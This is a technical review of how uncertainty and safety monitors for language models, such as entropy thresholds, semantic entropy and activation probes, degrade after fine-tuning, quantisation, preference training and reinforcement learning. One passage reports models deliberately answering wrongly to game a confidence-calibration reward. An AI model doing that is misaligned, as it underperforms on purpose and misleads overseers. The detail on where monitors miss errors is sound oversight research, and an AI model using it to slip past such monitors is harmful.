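Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained LoRA adapters for seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, using the same settings each time. They then tested the models on four-option questions in six other languages. Entropy is calculated over only the four options, so it can't exceed 2 bits. The table shows the average changes.

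| Model | Entropy (bits) | Probability of the right answer | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.63 | +0.23 | +22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.34 | +0.29 | +33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.19 | +0.05 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.02 | 0.00 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 | 0.00 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +0.42 | −0.01 | +1.3 |

Entropy fell sharply in the two GPT-OSS models, which started out poor at the task and learned it. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, entropy rose in every language tested, by between 0.11 bits (French) and 1.05 bits (Amharic), while the probability of the right answer barely changed. A monitor with a fixed entropy threshold would probably block that model's answers unnecessarily, mostly for speakers of Amharic and Maltese.

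The model was overconfident on Amharic before the adapter was added, so Haj Ahmed and colleagues can't be right to describe the rise in entropy there as an adapter blurring a well-calibrated model. Average entropy rose by 1.05 bits to at most 2 bits, so it started at 0.95 bits or less, which requires an average top probability of at least 52%. The model answered only 37% of the Amharic questions correctly, so the extra entropy may have brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. With 100 questions per language, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

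*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* covered 29 languages on one benchmark and 42 on another. It found that instruction tuning on data from widely used languages could greatly increase confidence in languages with little training data, while accuracy there improved slightly or not at all. A hospital that retested its monitor only in English would miss the increase.

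An adapter might do less damage than changing all the weights. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* compared the two methods on RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, using a task that involves judging how pairs of sentences relate. An adapter's rank sets its size.

| Method | Mean entropy | Mean top probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
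| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.149 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.152 |

The fully tuned model was the most certain and also by far the best calibrated, so its low entropy was justified in this case. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), the rank-4 adapter was worst calibrated on examples that human annotators disagreed on, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.289, against 0.055 on clear ones. These figures come from a single training run. Switching between full fine-tuning and an adapter would change average entropy about fourfold, even with the same training data.

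The advantage of full fine-tuning doesn't hold everywhere. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared it with LoRA on a larger RoBERTa model across several language tasks. LoRA was better calibrated on two of the tasks, while full fine-tuning had lower ECE on two others.

Even adapters designed to give good uncertainty estimates can fail on unfamiliar questions. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results for one such method, C-LoRA, on Llama 3.1 8B. After the model was trained on elementary science questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.065 on questions of the same kind and 0.056 to 0.071 on similar question sets. On chemistry and physics questions, ECE rose to 0.265 and 0.303, while accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40%. The base model also affects calibration. C-LoRA's ECE ranged from 0.044 to 0.168 on that paper's six training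 benchmarks, but *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports 0.016 to 0.088 for the same method on six benchmarks with the older Llama 2 7B.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained adapters on ten 4-bit models solely to predict whether each model would answer correctly. A probe trained along with each adapter produced the prediction. On held-out topics, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated before training.

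On topics far from the training data, though, the adapter's predictions mostly tracked how consistent the model's answers were. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The adapter gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), probably because the held-out problems closely resembled the training ones. Away from its training data, a purpose-built confidence adapter can therefore miss consistent errors, as semantic entropy does.

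### Quantisation can preserve confidence and lose accuracy

Quantisation rounds the model's weights without training on new examples. The rounding adds small errors to the logits and also alters the activations that probes use. Suppose it moves the logit gap between two options up or down by 0.5. If the gap was 4, the preferred option's probability stays between 97% and 99%. If the gap was 0.3, that probability goes from 57% to either 69% or 45%, and at 45% the model's answer changes. Rounding should therefore do the most harm where the model was already unsure.

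According to the literature review in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues found in 2024 that GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, raised calibration error and lowered confidence in the true labels. It disproportionately affected questions on which the original model was uncertain. The same review cites a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that the severity differed between model families.

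Average confidence shows little of quantisation's effect. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that it usually changed only slightly. The 4-bit models were a little less confident in most cases, although some combinations of model and dataset showed larger drops. Higher confidence also didn't consistently go with higher accuracy.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that quantisation can make confidence much less reliable in very small models. At 16 bits, the top option of a model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average probability of 68% and was correct 49% of the time, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.182. At 4 bits, the ECE was 0.332, because confidence held up while accuracy fell. If confidence stayed at exactly 68%, accuracy must have been around 35%, on questions where guessing would get 25%. The ECE of a model with 1.7 billion parameters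 rose less, from 0.240 to 0.284. An entropy monitor on the smaller model might raise about as many alarms as before while missing many more wrong answers.

The order of the options caused part of the problem. When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over four orders, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's ECE fell to 0.032 at 16 bits and 0.087 at 4 bits. The larger model's ECE was 0.084 at 16 bits and 0.086 at 4 bits, so almost none of the quantisation effect remained. When a model's answer changed with the order, any score based on a single order missed that uncertainty.

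ECE can stay stable while a monitor gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.80 on right answers and 0.50 on wrong ones. If quantisation changes these to 0.74 and 0.64, overall confidence is still 0.71, but the gap between right and wrong answers has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) looked at right and wrong answers separately and found that changes of this kind may not show up in averages.

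The same paper found that the damage depends on the sample text that many quantisation methods use to decide how to round. (This text is called "calibration data", but it is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities.) Generic web and encyclopedia text caused the largest average shifts in confidence, and with every choice of text, at least one measure got worse. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore need different thresholds if they were quantised with different sample text, so changing only that text still counts as an update.

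## What do preference training and reinforcement learning do to these signals?

Preference training and reinforcement learning usually make a model more certain and its repeated answers more alike, so an entropy threshold left unchanged tends to raise too few alarms afterwards. The effect on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones is less predictable. In some tests the scores stopped separating them, and in others they did so slightly better than before. Developers can also train a model specifically to give better uncertainty signals, but results so far are mixed.

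### Why rewards favour certainty

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) mostly studied pretrained models, but it also briefly tested one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which looked badly calibrated. Dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. For example, if one of two options leads by 4 logits, the division lowers its probability from 98% to 83%. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that no such adjustment could fix. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report for a similar finding that calibration got worse after instruction tuning and RLHF, even when accuracy improved.

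It is less clear which stage of training causes the damage. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly harmed calibration and that RLHF afterwards added little further harm, even over more epochs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruct versions, which have been through all of the developer's later training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7% and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the fixed text that marks each speaker's turn, raised ECE by another 2.7%. Changing the template can therefore shift a monitor's scores even if the weights stay the same.

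Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why pretrained models start out well calibrated. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, counting all phrasings together, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its training loss by making every phrasing of that answer a little less likely. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how often it will give each answer before it starts writing. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains. They conjectured that pretraining finds these improvements, and tested this in more than 650 experiments. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even small ones, while instruct models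 were often overconfident. Among three models built on Mistral 7B, the one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

A reward for correct answers creates a different incentive. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions for which the answer is A 70% of the time and B otherwise. Prediction loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If the model instead earns one point per correct answer and says A with probability p, its expected reward is

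0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is to say A every time. Ten samples will then always agree, and semantic entropy will be zero on all of these questions, including the 30% the model gets wrong.

DPO can push the same way. It trains on pairs of answers and widens m, the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer, measured relative to the starting model. The loss for one pair is ln(1 + e^(−m)). *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) points out that this loss keeps falling as m grows, so training can go on increasing the model's certainty about facts it never learned. The argument assumes that judges always prefer the same answer. If 30% of them preferred the other one, the average loss would be lowest at a finite margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

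### When ten samples give one answer

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu measured how often a model's ten sampled answers to a question all fell into one group. For an instruct model on TruthfulQA, a 790-question test built around common misconceptions, this happened on 40% of questions with one grouping method and 79% with another. To find the cause, Liu compared versions of three models on the first 200 questions.

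| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not released | 28.5% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tulu-3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause and that its severity depends on the training recipe. The second claim is better supported than the first. Zephyr's figures amount to three questions out of 200 after supervised fine-tuning and eight after DPO. Its average number of groups per question fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. In Tulu-3, whose last stage also includes reinforcement learning, the average rose from 9.02 to 9.31 during that stage, so preference training doesn't have to make answers more alike. Qwen3-14B shows by far the largest effect, but there is no intermediate version to show which stage produced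 it.

The headline rates also depend heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. The 40% comes from a rule that merges answers sharing enough pairs of adjacent characters, and the 79% from comparing embeddings. Mutual implication, the method Farquhar and colleagues used, put all ten answers in one group on only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions, against 28.5% with character pairs. Mutual implication probably splits answers too much, because two answers that make the same point with different details don't imply each other. Raising the length limit from 40 tokens to 200 also cut the rate from 32% to 8% on 50 questions. The robustness checks seem to contain an error, because the rate rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required for merging goes from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter rule can only split groups, so the rate should fall. The difference between Qwen's base and instruct models is too large for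 these problems to explain, but the 40% can't be assumed to hold for another system.

On questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, but token entropy still varied and reached 0.603. If the scores are normally distributed, a monitor with that AUROC and a 5% false-positive rate would catch only about 10% of the wrong answers. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Liu's grader, a small Llama model, agreed only moderately with the reference answers. On school maths, token entropy reached 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849.

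Liu stresses that Zephyr kept 66% of its base model's token entropy, but the loss is large for a monitor with a frozen threshold. Average entropy fell from 1.055 (standard deviation 0.302) after supervised fine-tuning to 0.776 (standard deviation 0.179) after DPO. If an operator had set the threshold to flag the most uncertain 5% of answers before DPO, it would be about 1.55, assuming a normal distribution. That is more than four standard deviations above the average after DPO, so the monitor would then flag almost nothing.

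### More confident errors, fewer needless alarms

Huang and colleagues gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and instruct models and counted the wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. The instruct models made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors as the base models. A monitor that flags every answer below 0.95 would have missed all of them.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged, base | Wrong answers flagged, instruct | Right answers flagged, base | Right answers flagged, instruct |
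|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.1% | 89.5% | 79.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 87.2% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 95.1% | 88.6% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 99.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.0% | 83.5% | 75.5% | 30.4% |

After the update, the monitor missed more errors, up to one in six, but raised far fewer false alarms. The threshold was impractical for the base models because it flagged at least three-quarters of their correct answers. The 10- to 35-fold increases in missed errors are partly due to the base models rarely being that confident about any answer. If the scores for correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spreads, the distance between the two distributions shrank in three models and grew in the other two. Most of the change would then be a shift in the scores, which a new threshold can correct.

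Semantic entropy fared worse, with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruct models. For 68% of their confident errors, the instruct models gave the same wrong answer each time they were sampled. But Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, got a much better result from a similar model. They measured an AUROC of 0.745 for an instruct version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, one of the two question sets that Huang and colleagues used. The studies used different prompts, sampling settings and grading, and any of these may matter as much as the training.

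The control experiment by Huang and colleagues doesn't support their claim that most of the extra confident errors come from the changed weights rather than the chat template. In that experiment, Mistral's base model made 63 confident errors, while the instruct version made 1,630 with its template and 864 without it, so about half of the increase remained without the template. About a third remained for Qwen3-8B and about 15% for Llama 3 8B. These shares are rough because an instruct model without its template is working in an unfamiliar format.

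### Reinforcement learning on maths and code

According to *SCARL* (2026), a paper on a confidence-aware training method, reinforcement learning lowers entropy when the outputs a model is already most likely to produce also receive above-average rewards. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token dropped steadily during training, mainly on examples with high rewards, and that the outputs grew more alike. This could be harmless if the model became more certain only where it was right. Average entropy can't show whether this is the case, because it mixes successful attempts with failed ones and reasoning with formatting (*Not All Entropy Is Equal*, 2026).

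Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. A threshold one standard deviation below the old average would be more than five below the new one. The averages over five sets of competition-style problems were:

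| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Overconfidence (PCE) | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

Positive calibration error (PCE) counts only the bands in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose while ECE fell, so whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues define PCE as the sum of some of the terms in ECE, which means it could never exceed ECE. Their reported PCE is larger, so they probably averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bands. If so, the gap in those bands widened, even though overall calibration improved as the model got more answers right.

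The fall in AUROC matters more to an operator, because moving the threshold can't reverse it. But AUROC doesn't always fall. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three test sets (from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821), even though the training didn't reward accurate confidence. They also offer a proof that training on correctness alone must end with all the probability on a single solution. That claim is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns the same reward. However, the reward gives the model no reason to keep some probability on a second answer when it is unsure.

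### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can add such a reason. In a scheme called RLCR, the model states a confidence c along with its answer and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the best report on average is the true probability. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward works out to

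p² − (c − p)².

A model with a 70% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence and 0.43 if it states 95%. The highest average reward it can earn is p², where p is its chance of being right, so it also gains by answering as well as it can.

That second property is easy to lose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which schemes a model can game by answering wrongly on purpose. If the developer doubles the weight on the Brier term, the best expected reward for a real attempt is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets a reward of zero, so the model does better by giving that answer to every question it would probably miss, and its confidence on those questions would look perfectly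 calibrated. Tan and colleagues found that models did this selectively on realistic datasets when the scheme allowed it.

Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the model's stated confidence for both. Across the five maths sets, RLCR had an ECE of 0.139, compared with 0.372 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.532. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 56.5% compared with 57.4%. The loss in accuracy was larger on some hard problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, RLCR's accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues' method avoids most of this loss by rewarding the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, so that the confidence reward affects only the tokens in which the model states its confidence. It reached an ECE of 0.128 with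 60.8% accuracy.

The gain in ranking may be fragile. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on the same training set, and found that ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. They attribute this to the confidence values the model outputs before reinforcement learning. At that stage, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers, and their wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as their right ones. Reinforcement learning can reward only values the model outputs, and the update to each value is proportional to how often it appears. A model that outputs "40%" once in a thousand answers will therefore learn very little about when to use it. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one,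 but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for an answer is the average of the question's success rate and that answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The developers then pick equal numbers of examples for every target value and train the model on the reasoning from right answers only. This improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

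Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found the same bunching in models trained with RLCR and with Ma and colleagues' method, whose stated values were spread over the equivalent of fewer than ten levels. They stopped asking for a number. Instead they reserve two tokens, H and L, for high and low confidence, and compute

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(H) − z(L)))),

where z(H) and z(L) are the tokens' logits. This score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly rather than wait for the model to try a different number. It gave the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on maths and code. An operator would need access to token probabilities to use it.

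### Training for varied answers

The obvious remedy for semantic entropy is to keep the samples varied. Huang and colleagues tried to do this by capping the margin in DPO, with a lower cap when the original model was unsure. Once a pair reaches the cap, training stops widening its margin. After eight passes through the data, a Mistral model trained this way made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 under ordinary DPO. The counts were 1,612 and 1,890 after three passes, and 1,591 and 1,630 after one, so the cap does little when training is short.

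Li and colleagues trained models directly to vary their answers. In a pilot test, an instruct version of Llama 3 8B had repeated about 12% of its hallucinations identically in all ten samples. They fine-tuned three instruct models on several rewordings of each correct answer, then used DPO to favour varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The idea is that a trained model will vary only the wording when it knows the answer, but will also vary the facts when it is guessing.

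Averaged over three models and three question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.712 to 0.761. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same task raised it to 0.736, so only about half of the gain came from training for variety. DPO for variety, without the first step, improved AUROC in eight of the nine cases, which again suggests that the harm comes from what the preferences reward, not from the algorithm. The study measured performance across all thresholds and didn't test a threshold chosen before the training. Such a threshold would probably catch more wrong answers afterward, because the training raises entropy on them, but nobody has measured how its false-positive rate would change.

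Training can also teach a model to abstain where a monitor would have flagged its answer. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) computed semantic entropy for each training question and taught a Llama 3 model to reply "I don't know the answer" wherever it was above a threshold. This method needs no answer key, and it cut hallucinations in sentence-length answers by up to 30% compared with earlier abstention methods. Below the threshold, the model learned to repeat its usual answer whether or not it was right, so the method could reinforce its consistent errors. If a semantic entropy monitor were left running on the new model, ten samples that all say "I don't know" would have an entropy of zero, the same score as ten samples that agree on a fact, so the operator would have to detect abstentions separately.

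## Do monitors that read a model's internal activations hold up better?

Probes usually still work after quantisation, but the damage from fine-tuning ranges from almost none to severe. In one large benchmark, quantising a model rarely reduced a probe's ranking ability much, while adding an adapter often did. Another study found almost no loss even after developers retrained whole models on reasoning examples. Nearly all of this evidence comes from probes that detect harmful or private content in prompts, so it applies only indirectly to probes that estimate uncertainty.

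### The nearest thing to a direct test

The evidence matters here because some uncertainty monitors are probes, including Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probe and accuracy probes, which developers train on whether past answers were right. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) cites recent work that ranks probes among the best hallucination detectors, and it found simple linear probes surprisingly hard to beat. Both studies tested whether probes carry over to new tasks, but neither changed the underlying model.

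No published study seems to have tested a frozen uncertainty probe across a language model update. The closest is an anonymous 2026 study of vision-language models, which Shire and Kim describe in their review of related work. It used probes that predict a model's errors. Post-training mostly shifted all the scores by a similar amount, so their ranking held while the probabilities drifted away from the observed error rates. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, similarly finds that in text models the base model's internal features stay relevant after fine-tuning but activate in different patterns.

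The best evidence on text models comes from a probe that judges whether a statement in the prompt is true, such as one placing a city in a country. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed the probe's direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. They did this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with five sets of statements, then tested the probe on a sixth. On the supervised fine-tuned and instruct versions, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of a probe trained on the updated model itself.

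That result is encouraging, but judging a statement in the prompt is different from judging whether the model's own answer will be right. Du and colleagues also couldn't explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence. They examined entropy neurons, which scale the logits up or down without changing their order, but both models had largely the same ones.

How well a probe holds up after post-training also depends on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on base models and their post-trained versions. On tokens within the text, a base-model probe lost at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation on average, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.88. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, post-training reorganised the information. In four of six model families, even a newly trained probe recovered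 less of it there on at least one set of texts. Kossen and colleagues' probes read the last token of either the question or the answer, so post-training could affect them more than a probe that reads the middle of a prompt.

### Four monitors and twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and private personal information. Duan calls the fourth refusal-compliance, though it separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound similar. Each probe was a logistic regression on the model's activations at the final token of the prompt.

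Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation, three of them available only for Qwen. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, safety and the removal of private information, and another three merged those adapters into the model's weights. The twelfth was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model, here using safety data. With six layers and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 cells.

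| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The evidence is weaker than the number of cells makes it look, because the cells come from 21 updated models, and those in the last three rows come from only eight separate fine-tuning runs. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if every cell were independent. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals. The gap between LoRA and QLoRA may not be, because it is based on only two QLoRA runs, both on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data.

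Results also varied by monitor. The last column below is a rough calculation from Duan's medians, using the normal curves from earlier. Here d is the distance between the two groups' means, in standard deviations.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Share of d lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 12% |
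| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8% |

Part of the sevenfold difference between privacy and refusal-compliance probes comes from their different starting AUROCs. Losing a fifth of d would lower an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.975, but one of 0.848 to 0.794, which counts as a big drop. Privacy probes still lost the most, whether measured by d or AUROC. Duan suggests this is because the presence of a phone number or address is a narrow feature that training can easily displace, and because some of the adapters were trained to rewrite this kind of text.

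AUROC also understates the damage at strict thresholds. For harmful requests, the median detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points, even after the threshold was reset to maintain that false-positive rate. This figure is noisy because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two prompts.

The information the probes relied on mostly survived in the updated model's activations. In 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also restored most of the ranking without new labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones. Three safety adapters trained with different random seeds degraded the probes by similar amounts, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the results.

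### Predicting which probes will fail

Retesting every probe after every update takes work, so Duan tried to predict the damage using standard statistical models, such as random forests. Their inputs were all available before anyone tested the updated model, and included the kind of update, the monitored property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

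Duan scored each predictor by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Duan compared the predictors with lookup tables, which predict the average change seen in similar past cases.

| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
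| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

An operator with limited time could use these predictions to decide what to retest first. When Duan allowed retests of only 30% of the cells, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than a simpler ordering did.

The biggest gains in the table probably overstate how well the predictor works. Duan counts LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, although merging an adapter changed almost nothing, so a predictor tested on merged adapters had already trained on nearly identical cases. The third row best matches the situation of an operator with a new model. The gain there was the smallest and fell short of the 0.05 margin Duan had set. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide the order of retests and warns against using it to replace them.

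### A probe that survives distillation

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) asked whether an auditor could keep using a probe that detects harmful requests when developers build a new model from the same base. The study used four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by fine-tuning each base on 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model.

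Tsatsos trained each probe on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, such as requests about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Each probe was tested only on types of prompts it hadn't seen in training. The table shows how much AUROC changed when the same probe was applied to a successor model, and the angle by which the successor's safety direction had rotated. This direction runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones.

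| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: change | Distilled: angle | Chat: change | Chat: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

A rotation of 30 degrees should weaken a probe only mildly. If both groups of activations form round, equal clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.89. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. This is probably because a probe's score changes only when an activation moves along the probe's weights, and some of the rotation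 was in other directions.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated them by comparable amounts, so an operator who measured only the angle would learn little about whether the probe still worked.

The study can't rule out modest losses. The confidence intervals on XSTest extend to a fall of 0.045, and Tsatsos says they are too narrow. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053, but the base probes had AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.84. A classifier given only the words of the prompt reached 0.64. So the probes partly respond to alarming language, which may help explain their stability, since an update doesn't change the words in a prompt. An uncertainty probe probably benefits less from this, because a question's wording rarely shows whether a model can answer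 correctly.

### Simulated drift and the one-degree claim

The most alarming result comes from a study that simulated drift instead of updating a model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of small Qwen models. They scaled each embedding to a length of one, then added the drift. At a drift setting of 0.02, which they describe as about one degree, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

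Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong classifications still had a confidence above 0.8. Random noise pushes the classifier's scores across the threshold without making them smaller, so its confidence stays almost as high as before. An operator who tracked only the monitor's average confidence could miss a complete failure.

The one-degree figure is wrong for random noise, however. In the paper's equations, 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise added to each of 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is therefore about

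0.02 × √896 = 0.6,

compared with an embedding of length one. In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so the angle is arctan(0.6), or about 31 degrees. Another way to see the problem is that a typical coordinate of the embedding is only 1/√896 = 0.033, so the noise is about 60% as large as the coordinate it disturbs.

One degree does fit another kind of drift in the paper, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. But such a nearly uniform shift should barely change AUROC. Sahoo and colleagues report that AUROC fell to about 0.5 at the largest setting for all three kinds of drift they tried. For the fixed vector, this drop doesn't follow from their equations, so their code may differ from them.

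They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate from safe text. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruct model with 4 billion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. Other evidence points the opposite way. Probes that Tsatsos trained on the successor models beat the original probes in all eight cases, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that newly trained truth probes made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model.

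Random noise is also a poor imitation of a real update. It moves each text's embedding independently, whereas an update runs every text through the same changed weights, so the shifts can be systematic. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained two control adapters on random subsets of data with no meaningful difference between them. In all five architectures tested, a probe could still tell almost perfectly which adapter had produced an activation, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

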